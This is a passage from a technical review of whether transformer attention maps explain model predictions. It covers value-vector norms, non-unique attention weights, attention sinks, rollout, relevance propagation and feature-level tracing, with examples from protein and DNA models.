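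The first version of the paper reported this attention pattern in 87.5% of the failures and named it as the main cause, but did not report how often the pattern occurred when the model obeyed. Rana later fixed several errors and reran all the experiments. The corrected version found the pattern in 89.6% of the failures and 92.6% of the successes. The model failed on about 24% of the prompts with the pattern and about 32% of the prompts without it. Rana now concludes that the pattern cannot be a mechanism of failure and advises practitioners to monitor probabilities instead of attention. The instruction had raised the probability of the forbidden word in 27.2% of the failures, compared with 12.8% of the successes.

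Rana also took activations from a run without the prohibition and inserted them into a run with it. In prompts where the model had obeyed, replacing the whole residual stream at the last layer raised the probability of the forbidden word by 0.38. Replacing only the attention output of a single layer never changed the probability by more than 0.10. In a separate breakdown of the last layer, for prompts with a strong pull towards the forbidden word, the feed-forward block added 12.4 to that word's score in failures and 9.7 in successes, while attention subtracted 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes. Most of the difference between failures and successes therefore came from the feed-forward block, which attention maps do not cover.

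The same mistake is easy to make in biology. A paper might report that a model attends to a known binding motif in 90% of its correct predictions, but this means little without the figure for incorrect ones. Rana's result is limited because it comes from one fairly small model and one-word answers. Rana also averaged attention over layers, which could hide a head that responds to the words "do not", and leaves experiments on single heads to future work.

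## Why can a token with a large attention weight have little effect?

Pruthi and colleagues trained models to hide gender words. One of these models gave the words small attention weights but made their vectors longer, so they still affected the model's output. The reverse happens in ordinary transformers, where a token can receive most of a head's attention and add almost nothing to the head's output. Looking at a single head is enough to explain why, and it avoids the mixing across layers that complicates a whole network.

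### The length of the value vector

The output of a head for token i is a weighted sum over all tokens j:

$$y_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j)$$

Here α_ij is the attention weight from token i to token j, and f(x_j) is token j's value vector after multiplication by the head's output matrix. An attention map shows α_ij but not f(x_j). Suppose the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, as in the earlier softmax example, and the transformed value vectors have lengths 0.1, 2 and 1. Multiplying each weight by its vector's length gives contributions of length about 0.07, 0.5 and 0.09, so the first token contributes the least even though it receives two thirds of the attention.

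In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed measuring the length, or norm, of each weighted vector, ‖αf(x)‖, instead of the weight alone. They applied this norm-based analysis to BERT, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. BERT's input includes tokens that don't represent words, such as a classification token at the start and a separator token after each paragraph. Earlier studies had found that separators receive very large weights, yet changing those weights does not affect BERT's predictions of masked words. Clark and colleagues had suggested that a head attends to the separator when there is nothing useful to collect. They called this a "no-op", a programming term for an instruction that does nothing.

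The norms support that reading. Separators contributed little to the heads' outputs because their vectors tended to be shortest where their weights were largest. The rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators, −0.34 for the classification token and −0.25 for commas and periods. It was −0.06 for all other tokens, so the weights of ordinary words are not systematically misleading in this way.

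Attention weights are still an imprecise measure of a token's effect, because the vectors they multiply differ in length. In an average head, the standard deviation of the vectors' lengths was 22% of the mean, and in the most variable head the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. A spread of 22% would rarely reverse the order of two tokens with weights of 0.67 and 0.09, but it can easily reorder tokens with similar weights. BERT also gives frequent words shorter vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75 between frequency rank and length), while their attention weights show almost no such pattern (0.06).

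Kobayashi and colleagues tested a translation model's attention against German and English word pairs that people had marked as corresponding. They inferred pairs from the attention from English to German words and calculated an alignment error rate, which is 0 for perfect agreement with the human annotators. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8 with raw attention weights and 25.0 with norms, which combine the weights with vector lengths. The norms also did better than Ding and colleagues' gradient method and the alignment program fast_align (28.4), but worse than GIZA++, another alignment program (21.0). The finding that attribution methods align words better than attention therefore holds for raw weights but not for norms.

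Choosing the right row of the attention map reduced the error more than using the norms did. When the model takes in the English word "a" and produces "student", the early layers attend to the German word for "a". With the weights in the best layer, matching that row to the output word, "student", gives an error of 47.7, while matching it to the input word, "a", gives 29.8.

Norms can mislead too, because they measure a vector's length but not its direction. If three tokens contribute the vectors (3, 0), (−3, 0) and (0, 1), the first two are the longest but cancel out, so the output is just the third. Norms also count content that all tokens share. If every transformed value vector is (10, 0) plus a small token-specific part, the output contains (10, 0) whatever the weights are, because the weights sum to 1. A long vector may also point in a direction that does not affect later layers. A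 norm measures what a token adds to one head's output better than a weight does, but it does not show that the prediction depends on the token.

### Different weights, same output

Suppose three tokens have the single numbers 1, 2 and 3 as their values instead of vectors. Weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 give an output of 2, and so do weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The middle token can have any weight from 0 to 1 without changing the output, as long as the other two share the rest equally, so nobody could tell its weight from the output alone.

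In a real head, each value is a vector of perhaps 64 numbers, so new weights have to reproduce all 64 numbers in the head's output. But there are also many more weights to adjust. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proves that once the sequence is long enough, infinitely many sets of weights produce exactly the same output. Jain and Wallace's adversarial weights, by contrast, only had to keep the prediction roughly the same.

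1. Stack the transformed value vectors as the rows of a matrix T, with one row for each of the d_s tokens. If A is the matrix of attention weights, the head's output is AT.
2. Every row of T comes from a value vector of d_v numbers, where d_v is the head dimension. At most d_v rows can therefore be linearly independent, so the rank of T is at most d_v.
3. The lists of numbers ã for which ãT = 0 form what mathematicians call the left null space of T. Its dimension is d_s minus the rank of T, which is at least d_s − d_v. Adding any such ã to a row of weights leaves the output unchanged.
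4. The new weights must also sum to 1, so the entries of ã must sum to 0. This extra condition removes at most one dimension and leaves at least d_s − d_v − 1.
5. No weight may be negative. Softmax only produces weights above zero, so a small enough multiple of ã can be added without making any of them negative.

For a protein of 300 amino acids and a head dimension of 64, the null space has at least 300 − 64 = 236 dimensions, and at least 235 remain once the weights must sum to 1. The 650-million-parameter version of ESM-2, a widely used protein model from Meta, has this head dimension because it divides vectors of 1,280 numbers among 20 heads. A peptide of 50 amino acids would normally have unique weights in the same head. The proof does not show that the alternative weights differ much from the original ones. If one token has nearly all the attention, the other weights are close to zero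 and there may be little room to change them.

Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of the weights that cannot affect the output. They project each row of the map onto the null space and subtract the result:

$$A^{\perp}=A-\mathrm{Projection}_{\mathrm{LN}(T)}A$$

They call the remainder effective attention. In BERT, it is identical to ordinary attention for texts shorter than 64 tokens, and the correlation between the two falls as texts get longer. In effective attention, the peak on separators in the middle layers disappears, as it does in the norm-based analysis.

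Effective attention can contain negative numbers and need not sum to 1. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, consider this a serious drawback, because people find it hard to interpret a mixture with negative amounts. They remove only those changes that also keep the sum of the weights at 1, and call the result efficient attention. They also present a proof that efficient attention is never negative, but the proof is wrong, as the three-token example shows:

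| Original weights on values 1, 2, 3 | Output | Effective attention | Efficient attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.20, 0.40 | 2 | 0.14, 0.29, 0.43 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 | 2 | 0.14, 0.29, 0.43 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| 0.90, 0.09, 0.01 | 1.11 | 0.08, 0.16, 0.24 | 0.78, 0.33, −0.11 |

Naim and Asher tested efficient attention on recurrent classifiers like those in the 2019 dispute. Replacing the original weights with it barely changed the predictions, and classifiers with clearly different efficient attention made different predictions. Both results confirm that the calculation works, but the algebra already guarantees that efficient attention preserves the attention layer's output and that different efficient attention gives a different output. The experiments do not test whether the tokens with the largest efficient weights are the ones that matter.

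Both corrections, effective and efficient attention, describe the output for the current values. They are a poor guide to what would happen if a token's content changed, which is usually what a biologist wants to know. In the table, if the middle value rises from 2 to 3 and the weights stay the same, the output rises by 0.2 with the weights in the first row and by 0.8 with those in the second. The original weights give these amounts exactly. The corrections discard the difference, since effective attention gives 0.29 for both rows and efficient attention gives 0.33 for both.

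Another objection is that a head may be unable to produce the alternative weights. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, point out that a head has to compute its weights from queries and keys. If these vectors have 64 numbers each, the matrix of scores that goes into softmax has a rank of at most 64, so the head cannot produce every possible map. They sampled film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens and built 1,000 alternative maps for each review by Brunner and colleagues' method. The head could not have produced any of these maps.

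Bhardwaj and colleagues generated these maps at random, and random matrices nearly always have full rank, so the experiment does not rule out carefully chosen alternatives. They still consider attention weights prone to being non-unique. But a rough count suggests that the problem is smaller than 235 dimensions. With the keys and values fixed, a head can vary only the 64 numbers in a token's query, and it has to match 64 numbers in the output, so the attention weights usually cannot change gradually without changing the output.

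They also built small classifiers with longer value vectors, whose attention weights stayed unique for inputs of up to about 380 tokens. With keys of 64 numbers, this design classified 87.7% of IMDB reviews correctly, against 80.3% for the standard one. Weights can therefore be unique without lowering accuracy, at least in one-layer text classifiers.

The non-uniqueness result concerns whether someone could work out the attention weights from the output. This is a more basic limit on its use as an argument against attention maps, because the trained model computes one set of weights for each input and researchers can read them directly. The result does show that two very different maps can have the same effect on a given input, so a difference between the maps of two heads, or of two training runs, does not by itself show that they passed on different information.

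### Attention sinks

Attention sinks receive large weights from almost every other token, whatever the text is about. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies of them. In Llama and similar language models, the first token often receives the largest weight in 98% of the heads. In BERT, the sinks are mostly separators and the classification token, and in image models they are often patches of plain background. If each row of an attention map shows the weights that one token assigns, a sink appears as a bright vertical column.

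The usual explanation is that a head's attention weights must sum to 1 even when the head has no useful information to add, and lowering all its scores equally does not change the weights. The head can still produce an output close to zero by putting nearly all the weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that some tasks require a softmax transformer to put large attention weight on a token that contributes almost nothing to the output. In one such task, the model must output the average of the preceding tokens when it reaches a special trigger token, and zero everywhere else. If a one-layer model put substantial weight on ordinary tokens at a position where the output should be zero, their transformed value vectors would have to be close to zero. The model could then not output the average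 of such tokens at the trigger. The start token has no content to preserve, so its vector can be zero. As the error approaches zero, the weight on the start token must therefore approach 1 at every position except the trigger.

For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position. Ran-Milo also showed that the task needs no sink if the head replaces softmax with ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero and does not force the weights to sum to 1. Models he trained on the task behaved as predicted in both cases. The task is artificial, but it resembles what other researchers have seen in real language models. One head in Gemma 7B responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start token. A head in Llama 2-7B is active on computer code but attends almost entirely to the first token on ordinary prose.

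The proof shows why a sink can be useful, but not how a model creates one. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the mechanism in a small language model by altering its parts. They measured the average weight on the first token from tokens in the second half of a text:

| Change to GPT-2 | Average weight on the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
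| Erase the identity of the first token | 0.561 |
| Give the first token the position code of the second | 0.017 |
| Remove the constant that each head adds to its queries | 0.251 |
| Skip all feed-forward blocks | 0.283 |

The sink depends on position and hardly at all on which token is there. The first feed-forward block turns the code for position 1 into a vector with a few very large entries. The key matrices and the constant in the queries then convert these entries into a high attention score, whichever token is attending. But other models lack one or another of these components and still have sinks, so Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that different architectures produce sinks in different ways.

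Sinks may also keep token representations from blending too much across many layers, as *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues. This is compatible with the no-op reading, since a head that adds nothing to a token's representation also mixes in no information from other tokens. In the paper's experiments, when a model had always been trained with a start token, removing that token at inference removed the sink and greatly reduced performance.

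Some sinks do have an effect, however. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, distinguish sinks with value vectors close to zero from "broadcast" sinks, which have value vectors of ordinary length and add much the same vector to every token. The two look alike on an attention map. They found both kinds in DINOv2, an image model. The near-zero sinks were mostly in early and middle layers and had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, while the broadcast sinks were in deeper layers.

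They proved a bound that explains why length is a good test. Suppose a sink takes 95% of the attention, no other value vector is longer than 1, and the head's output is no longer than 0.05. The sink's value vector can then be no longer than about 0.11, because the other tokens have too little weight to cancel a longer one.

Fesser and colleagues' experiments on the two kinds of sink separate the effect of a token's content from the effect of the attention it receives. For a near-zero sink, setting the value vector to exactly zero hardly changed the model's final representations, but blocking attention to the sink changed them considerably. The weight moved to other tokens, so the head added content that it would otherwise have left out. For a broadcast sink, setting the value to zero also had a large effect, but replacing it with the same sink's value from another image had a much smaller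 one. These sinks therefore seem to pass on mostly the same content for every image. The experiments covered only image models, and the balance between the two kinds may differ in other types of model.

Softmax complicates the use of effective attention on sinks. Effective attention removes the weight on a token with a zero vector, because changing that weight alone would not affect the output. But softmax weights sum to one, so one weight cannot change alone. Weight on the sink reduces the weight on other tokens, so it matters a great deal even though the sink token itself contributes nothing.

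### Sinks in protein and DNA models

Protein models usually add tokens at the start and end of each sequence, which are obvious candidates for sinks. *Pre-training Protein Language Models with Label-Agnostic Binding Pairs* (2020) describes attention maps in which the second layer attended mostly to the start token and the third to both the start and end tokens. Attention to both generally declined in higher layers and after fine-tuning, although many tokens attended to the start token again in the last layer. These observations, from a few maps of one model, fit the no-op reading, but the large weights would look the same if the start and end tokens passed information about the whole protein to other tokens.

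In a protein model, a bright column can also come from a head that favours particular amino acids. Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Meets Biology*, studied how ESM-3 fills in a masked amino acid when the protein contains a similar segment elsewhere. Of the 149 heads they consistently found important for this task, 43 favoured particular amino acids. Some of these attend to the same kinds of amino acid from everywhere in the sequence, which produces vertical columns in their maps. The heads made a small contribution to the final prediction, so a column over certain amino acids does not show that a head is idle. A researcher has to look at the value vectors, or switch off the head, to find out whether it is.

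For DNA models the evidence is less direct. Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Low-Cost Genomic Foundation Models via Outlier Removal*, wanted to compress DNABERT-2 so that it would run on cheap hardware. A few extremely large activations make this difficult, and they attribute these outliers to softmax, which gives large weights to tokens with little content. They replaced it with

$$\mathrm{Softmax}_1(S)_i=\frac{e^{S_i}}{1+\sum_j e^{S_j}}$$

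The extra 1 in the denominator lets the weights sum to less than 1. Three scores of −5 give weights of about 0.007 each, instead of the one third each that standard softmax gives, so the head can add almost nothing to the output without needing a sink.

A model trained from scratch with this function had far fewer outliers than the original. Its average kurtosis, a measure of how extreme the outliers are, was 92% lower, and its largest activation was 83% lower. At full precision, it was about as accurate as the original (59.7 against 59.1, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance). When Luo and colleagues stored weights and activations in 8 bits, the new model scored 57.3 and the original 33.6. Switching to the function late in training lowered the average kurtosis only from 270.9 to 251.4.

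These results suggest that softmax causes the same problem in DNABERT-2 as in language models. But Luo and colleagues measured activations, not the share of attention each token receives, so the results do not show which tokens in a DNA sequence act as sinks or how much attention they receive.

### Leaving out the special tokens

A common remedy is to delete the columns for special tokens and rescale the remaining weights so that each row sums to 1 again. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (Mutisya and Mugane, 2026) applies this to attention from the translated sentence to the original in NLLB-200, Meta's translation model for 200 languages. For four African languages, the token that marks the end of the sentence received 78% to 87% of the attention, and the words received only 9% to 17%. The paper later gives the words' share as 30% to 35%, so the exact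 figures are uncertain. Before filtering, the four languages looked almost the same because the end token dominated every average. Filtering revealed differences between them, such as more widely spread attention for Somali.

Mutisya and Mugane also report that filtering raised the similarity between the model's attention and perfectly even attention from 36.7% to 70.7%. Much of this increase is arithmetic, because removing one very large number from a list makes the rest look more even, whatever the model is doing.

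Filtering makes the pattern among ordinary tokens visible and stops the sink from dominating averages over heads, but rescaling hides how active the head was. Suppose one amino acid gives 98% of its attention to the start token, 1.5% to residue 85 and 0.5% to residue 120. After rescaling, the last two weights become 75% and 25%, exactly as if the start token had received no attention. If a researcher then averages over heads, a nearly inactive head counts as much as an active one. Deleting the columns without rescaling avoids this.

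Filtering out special tokens also misses sinks that form on ordinary tokens. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) reports that, in language models, other uninformative tokens become sinks partway through the network, just as the sink on the start token weakens. Filtering also ignores the value vectors, so a remaining token with a large weight may still have a very short vector. Multiplying each weight by the length of its transformed value vector fixes both problems when the sinks have short vectors, and it doesn't require a list of tokens to exclude. It does not remove broadcast sinks, whose vectors have ordinary length.

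## Can attention be traced from a prediction back to the input?

Multiplying each attention weight by the length of its value vector helps show what one head adds to one token. But a prediction depends on many heads in many layers, and a scientist usually wants to know how much each input token contributes to it. Attention weights above the first layer do not show this directly, because the vectors they multiply no longer represent single tokens.

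### How tokens mix with depth

If a head in the tenth layer of a protein model attends to position 7, it may be collecting information that earlier layers moved there from position 40. A heat map would then mark amino acid 7 even though the information came from amino acid 40.

Brunner and colleagues measured this mixing in BERT, using 408 short texts with an average of 58 tokens. They calculated how sensitive each vector in each layer was to a small change in every input token, and expressed each sensitivity as a share of the total. The token at the vector's own position had a median share of 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth. That token always had the largest share in the first three layers, but in the last two, another token had a larger share in 30% of cases.

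Tokens remain easier to identify in late layers than these figures suggest. Brunner and colleagues also trained a linear map to recover input vectors from last-layer vectors, and the result matched the right token in the text 93% of the time. The two results are compatible because telling one token from about 57 others takes little information. The vector at position 7 in a late layer usually still identifies token 7, but it also contains a lot of information from other tokens, and the attention weight does not show which of these the head uses.

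Training also affects how well information about each input token is preserved through the layers. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) describes work by Voita and colleagues, who found that in causal language models, information about earlier tokens fades as the network forms its prediction of the next one. Masked models, the type that includes ESM-1b, partly lose token identity in the early layers and rebuild it in the last ones.

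### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace attention back to the input. The simpler one, attention rollout, has three steps:

1. Average the maps of all the heads in each layer.
2. Average the result with the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This represents the residual stream, which carries each token's own vector past the heads.
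3. Multiply the resulting matrices together, from the top layer down to the first.

For a network with two tokens and two layers, the attention maps might be

$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0.8\\0.6&0.4\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1\\0.3&0.7\end{pmatrix}$$

Averaging each with the identity matrix and multiplying gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.95&0.05\\0.15&0.85\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.4\\0.3&0.7\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.585&0.415\\0.345&0.655\end{pmatrix}$$

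In the top map, the first token attends to itself with weight 0.9 and to the second token with weight 0.1. Rollout changes these weights to 0.585 and 0.415. Most of the second token's share (0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38) comes through the first token's position, because the first layer had already mixed information from the second token into that position. The remaining 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035 comes through the second token's own position.

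Attention flow uses the same averaged matrices but treats the weights as the capacities of pipes. Each input token's score is the largest amount that could flow to it from a given token in the top layer. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so the first token's score for itself is 0.6 + 0.05 = 0.65, and its score for the second token is 0.4 + 0.05 = 0.45. The scores don't have to add up to 1, because the method calculates each one separately. Attention flow is much slower, since its computing time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens.

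Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. They then ranked the words by both methods, by the effect of blanking out each word, and by gradient. They also compared both methods with gradients on a sentiment task, using DistilBERT. The table gives the average rank correlations.

| Method | Verb task, blanking out | Verb task, gradient | DistilBERT, gradient |
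|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, first layer | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| Raw attention, last layer | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Rollout | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Flow | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

Rollout is far better than raw attention from the last layer, but hardly better than raw attention from the first layer, where the tokens have not yet mixed. On DistilBERT, no version of attention agrees with the gradients, but Neely and colleagues found that few pairs of methods agree on that model.

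Rollout needs an adjustment for causal models. Tokens in these models attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, so multiplying the attention maps concentrates weight at the start of the sequence. Abnar and Zuidema advise correcting for the number of tokens each position can attend to. An attention sink on the first token would concentrate even more weight there.

### What rollout leaves out

Rollout uses only attention weights. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that it ignores the value vectors and the feed-forward blocks. If the second token in the example were a sink with value vectors of zero, it would contribute nothing to the first token, but rollout would still give it 0.415. Rollout also assumes that the heads and the residual stream contribute equally in each layer, although heads that add very little should count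 for much less than half.

Rollout also produces the same map whichever output one wants to explain. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) shows images that contain two different objects, where rollout's single map has to explain both labels. Rollout would have the same limitation with a DNA model that predicts a gene's activity in liver and in brain from a shared network.

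Rollout also cannot show whether a token counts for or against a prediction. One of Abnar and Zuidema's test sentences begins "the article on", continues with "large systems" and stops before the verb. The model correctly predicted a singular verb, and both rollout and flow gave high scores to "article" and "systems". "Article" is a reason to expect a singular verb, but "systems", if it had any effect, probably pushed the model towards a plural one.

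In the text classifiers from the 2019 dispute, each word contributes its attention weight times its score for the answer "yes". Suppose three words have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and scores of −1, 4 and 2. They contribute −0.6, 1.2 and 0.2, which add up to 0.8, so the model answers "yes". The word with the most attention is the only one that lowers the total.

### The faithfulness violation test

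*Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) tests for this problem by removing the token with the largest score, positive or negative, from each input. Removing a token with a positive score should lower the model's confidence in its prediction, and removing one with a negative score should raise it. The opposite result counts as a violation.

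They tested nine scoring methods, including rollout, on nine datasets of texts and images. To reduce the effect of unnatural inputs, they removed tokens in three different ways and averaged the results. None of the methods was free of violations. Raw attention and attention multiplied by vector length did worst, since neither can ever be negative, and reached violation rates of about 40% on some models that answer questions about images. Attention multiplied by its gradient did best on almost every model. Liu and colleagues also split the gradient into its sign and its size:

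| Score | Restaurant and shop reviews (Yelp) | News topics (AG News) | Questions about images (VQA 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Attention × size of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Attention × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

A token with no real effect would fail this test about half the time, because even a tiny change in confidence counts. A 40% rate is close to that, so many violations probably come from tokens that hardly matter rather than from strong evidence against the prediction. This would explain why the size of the gradient helps even without its sign, as it favours tokens with a clear effect.

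The test also suits gradient-based methods, because an attention weight times its gradient estimates the effect of setting that weight to zero, which is one of the three ways Liu and colleagues removed a token. In the example with three words, the gradient for each weight is the word's score, so the product gives the exact contributions of −0.6, 1.2 and 0.2. In a deep network the product is only an approximation, and the violation rates of almost all methods rose as Liu and colleagues added layers.

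Heavily attended items can also make predictions less accurate. Yu and Ha (2026), in *Warranted Attention*, studied a model that predicts facts from a record of past events. When they added a direct path from the attended events to the model's output, accuracy fell slightly on three datasets. A learned gate that could weaken each event's contribution recovered between about two thirds and all of the lost accuracy.

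### Propagating relevance through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the score of the predicted class and distributes it backwards, one layer at a time, in proportion to what each input added. Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 5, and its output of 10 is the sum of 8, 3 and −1. Its inputs then receive 4, 1.5 and −0.5. The total stays at 5, so the scores of the input tokens should add up to the score of the predicted class. Early versions for transformers applied these rules only inside the attention blocks and left out the feed-forward blocks, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025).

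Chefer and colleagues combined relevance with gradients and kept the structure of rollout. In place of the average attention map of layer b, they used

$$\bar{A}_b=I+\mathrm{mean}_{\text{heads}}\big(\nabla A_b\odot R_b\big)^{+}$$

Here ∇A_b is the gradient of the chosen class's score with respect to each attention weight, and R_b is the relevance of each weight. The symbol ⊙ multiplies them entry by entry, and the plus sign sets negative values to zero. They then multiplied these matrices through the layers. The resulting map depends on the class, gives little weight to heads that do not affect that class, and reflects the influence of the values and feed-forward blocks through the gradients and relevance. But the method discards negative evidence, so it cannot show which tokens count against the class.

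They tested it on an image transformer by masking pixels in order of importance and measuring the average accuracy. Accuracy should fall quickly when the most important pixels are masked first and slowly when the least important are masked first. They also compared the maps with outlines of the objects.

| Method | Most important first (lower is better) | Least important first (higher is better) | Pixels that match the outline |
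|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 24.0% | 45.6% | 67.8% |
| Rollout | 20.1% | 53.1% | 73.5% |
| Chefer and colleagues, last layer only | 18.0% | 52.4% | 78.3% |
| Chefer and colleagues, all layers | 17.0% | 54.2% | 79.7% |

Most of the improvement over raw attention comes from the gradients and relevance, and tracing through all the layers adds a little more. Comparing the maps with object outlines measures only their plausibility, because the map for a model that recognises huskies by the snow should highlight the snow, which lies outside the dog's outline.

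More recent versions of LRP differ in how they treat the product of attention weights and values, both of which depend on the input. CP-LRP holds the weights fixed and passes all the relevance to the values. AttnLRP splits the relevance equally between the values and the weights, then passes the weights' share back through softmax to the queries and keys.

Splitting a product's relevance equally between its two factors makes the scores depend on the order of multiplication, even when the function is the same. You et al. demonstrate this with x₁x₂x₃, which equals 24 for inputs of 2, 3 and 4. A network that first multiplies x₁ by x₂ gives the inputs relevances of 6, 6 and 12, while one that first multiplies x₂ by x₃ gives them 12, 6 and 6. Leave-one-out gives every input a score of 24 in both networks, because setting any of them to zero makes the output zero.

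### How traces fare in recent tests

You et al. compared the two versions of LRP on sentiment tasks with BERT. CP-LRP, which holds the attention weights fixed, agreed better with leave-one-out, and fixing the weights helped most in the middle and late layers. AttnLRP usually does better, though, in tests that remove many tokens one after another.

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) reports a test of that kind on GPT-2 with 300 sentences. Tokens were erased from most to least relevant and then in the opposite order. Each order gave a curve of the model's probability for the target word, and a larger area between the two curves means a better ranking. The paper's own method, UNPACK, scored 0.085, AttnLRP 0.066, CP-LRP 0.049 and a random order −0.001. Information Flow Routes, which traces the size of the vectors through the residual stream, scored 0.084, although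 its relevance scores are never negative and do not depend on the word being explained. A method can therefore do very well on this test and still have the sign problem.

The other comparisons from 2026 also favour methods that follow more than the attention weights. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), AttnLRP needed an average of 1.7 tokens to correct a language model's mistake and CP-LRP about 2.0, and both succeeded in all 60 cases. Plain gradients needed 3.7 tokens and succeeded in 96.7%. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) introduced a method that outperformed rollout, raw attention and gradients on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in tests of factual recall, reading comprehension and sentiment. The first comparison is more reliable because AttnLRP, CP-LRP and gradients were not new, and researchers who propose a new method nearly always report that it comes first.

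Methods that work on one architecture can fail on another. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 methods on 10 image models and found that no earlier method was reliable on all of them. Rollout is undefined for models such as Swin, which compute attention within small windows of the image. On five models, applying existing LRP rules made the relevance either vanish or grow several times too large, but the maps still highlighted the right object. Testing whether a map highlights the right object can be very easy to pass. On images with large objects in the middle, a fixed blob at the centre got a near-perfect score.

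Even an accurate account of contributions does not establish what the prediction depends on. Chen and colleagues studied short texts that name two people, such as Alice and Bob, then name Bob again as the giver of a drink and stop just before the recipient. GPT-2 completes them with "Alice". Earlier experiments had changed the activations of attention heads to identify those that cause this answer. UNPACK also attributed much of the answer to these heads, but it attributed some to parts of the first layer as well. In control sentences where no name was repeated, the known heads in layers 2 to 6 appeared in the traces 30 to 70 percentage points less often, while the first-layer parts appeared about as often as before. The first layer seems to contribute much the same thing to every sentence, which the trace of a single sentence cannot show.

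### Why does a head attend where it does?

Rollout and CP-LRP take the attention weights as given, so they do not explain why heads attend to particular words. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this gap with an example from Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with another "Aunt", which the model follows with "Sally". A trace leads from this answer to the earlier "Sally", but Kamath and colleagues do not consider this a useful explanation, because it does not show why the heads attended to that word.

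To find out, they used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a vector as a sum of a few learned features. People can often describe what such a feature responds to, for example the name of an aunt or uncle. The score that a head computes before softmax is a product of a query and a key, so it splits into one term for each pair of features:

$$\text{score}=\sum_i\sum_j a_i\,b_j\,\big(u_i^{T}W_{QK}\,v_j\big)+\text{bias and error terms}$$

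Here a_i is the strength of feature u_i at the attending token, b_j is the strength of feature v_j at the attended token, and W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. When the model completes "Aunt Mary" with "Sue", the heads combine two separate clues, since one large term pairs "Mary" with "token after Mary" and another pairs the aunt-or-uncle feature with itself.

Kamath and colleagues checked such explanations by changing the features. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow. One group of heads attends to "banana" when the stated colour fits, and another group when it does not. The answer changed to "No" when the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in only these heads' queries. In the "Aunt Sally" example, they had to alter 3% to 10% of the model's heads. Fewer than half as many were enough when they kept the other heads' attention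 fixed, so they suspect that later heads make up for the ones that stop attending. For the same reason, a model may be using a head even if switching it off changes nothing.

Other methods find these features without sparse autoencoders. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, look for the few directions in the residual stream that cause a head to attend to a token. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) presents a method that finds matching query and key features without training another network. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), further training made a model's attention sparser, which left fewer connections to explain. In a prompt about opposites, five key-query pairs carried 80% of the influence of the "large" features on the answer "small".

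These methods explain the score more directly than they explain the weight, since a token may also receive a large weight because the other tokens scored low. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the other tokens' scores, but they have no automatic way to find which ones mattered.

Much of the remaining computation happens in the feed-forward blocks. When Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, its heads attend to the option "1945" because a "correct answer" feature is active there. That feature seems to combine information about 1945 and the end of the war, but Kamath and colleagues could not trace the computation further because the autoencoders did not capture part of it.

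LRP and UNPACK pass credit through feed-forward blocks, but the credit each input receives does not show how a block combines its inputs. Suppose one block outputs 1 if a protein has both a certain lysine and a certain glutamate, and 0 otherwise, while another block adds 0.5 for each. If the protein has both amino acids, each block outputs 1, and an equal split gives each amino acid 0.5. Mutating the glutamate would lower the first block's output to 0 but the second's only to 0.5.

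## What do attention maps reveal in protein language models?

Proteins are the most favourable case for reading biology from attention maps, because researchers can check the maps against the measured structures of many thousands of proteins. They can test whether residues (the amino acids of a chain) with high attention weights between them are also in contact.

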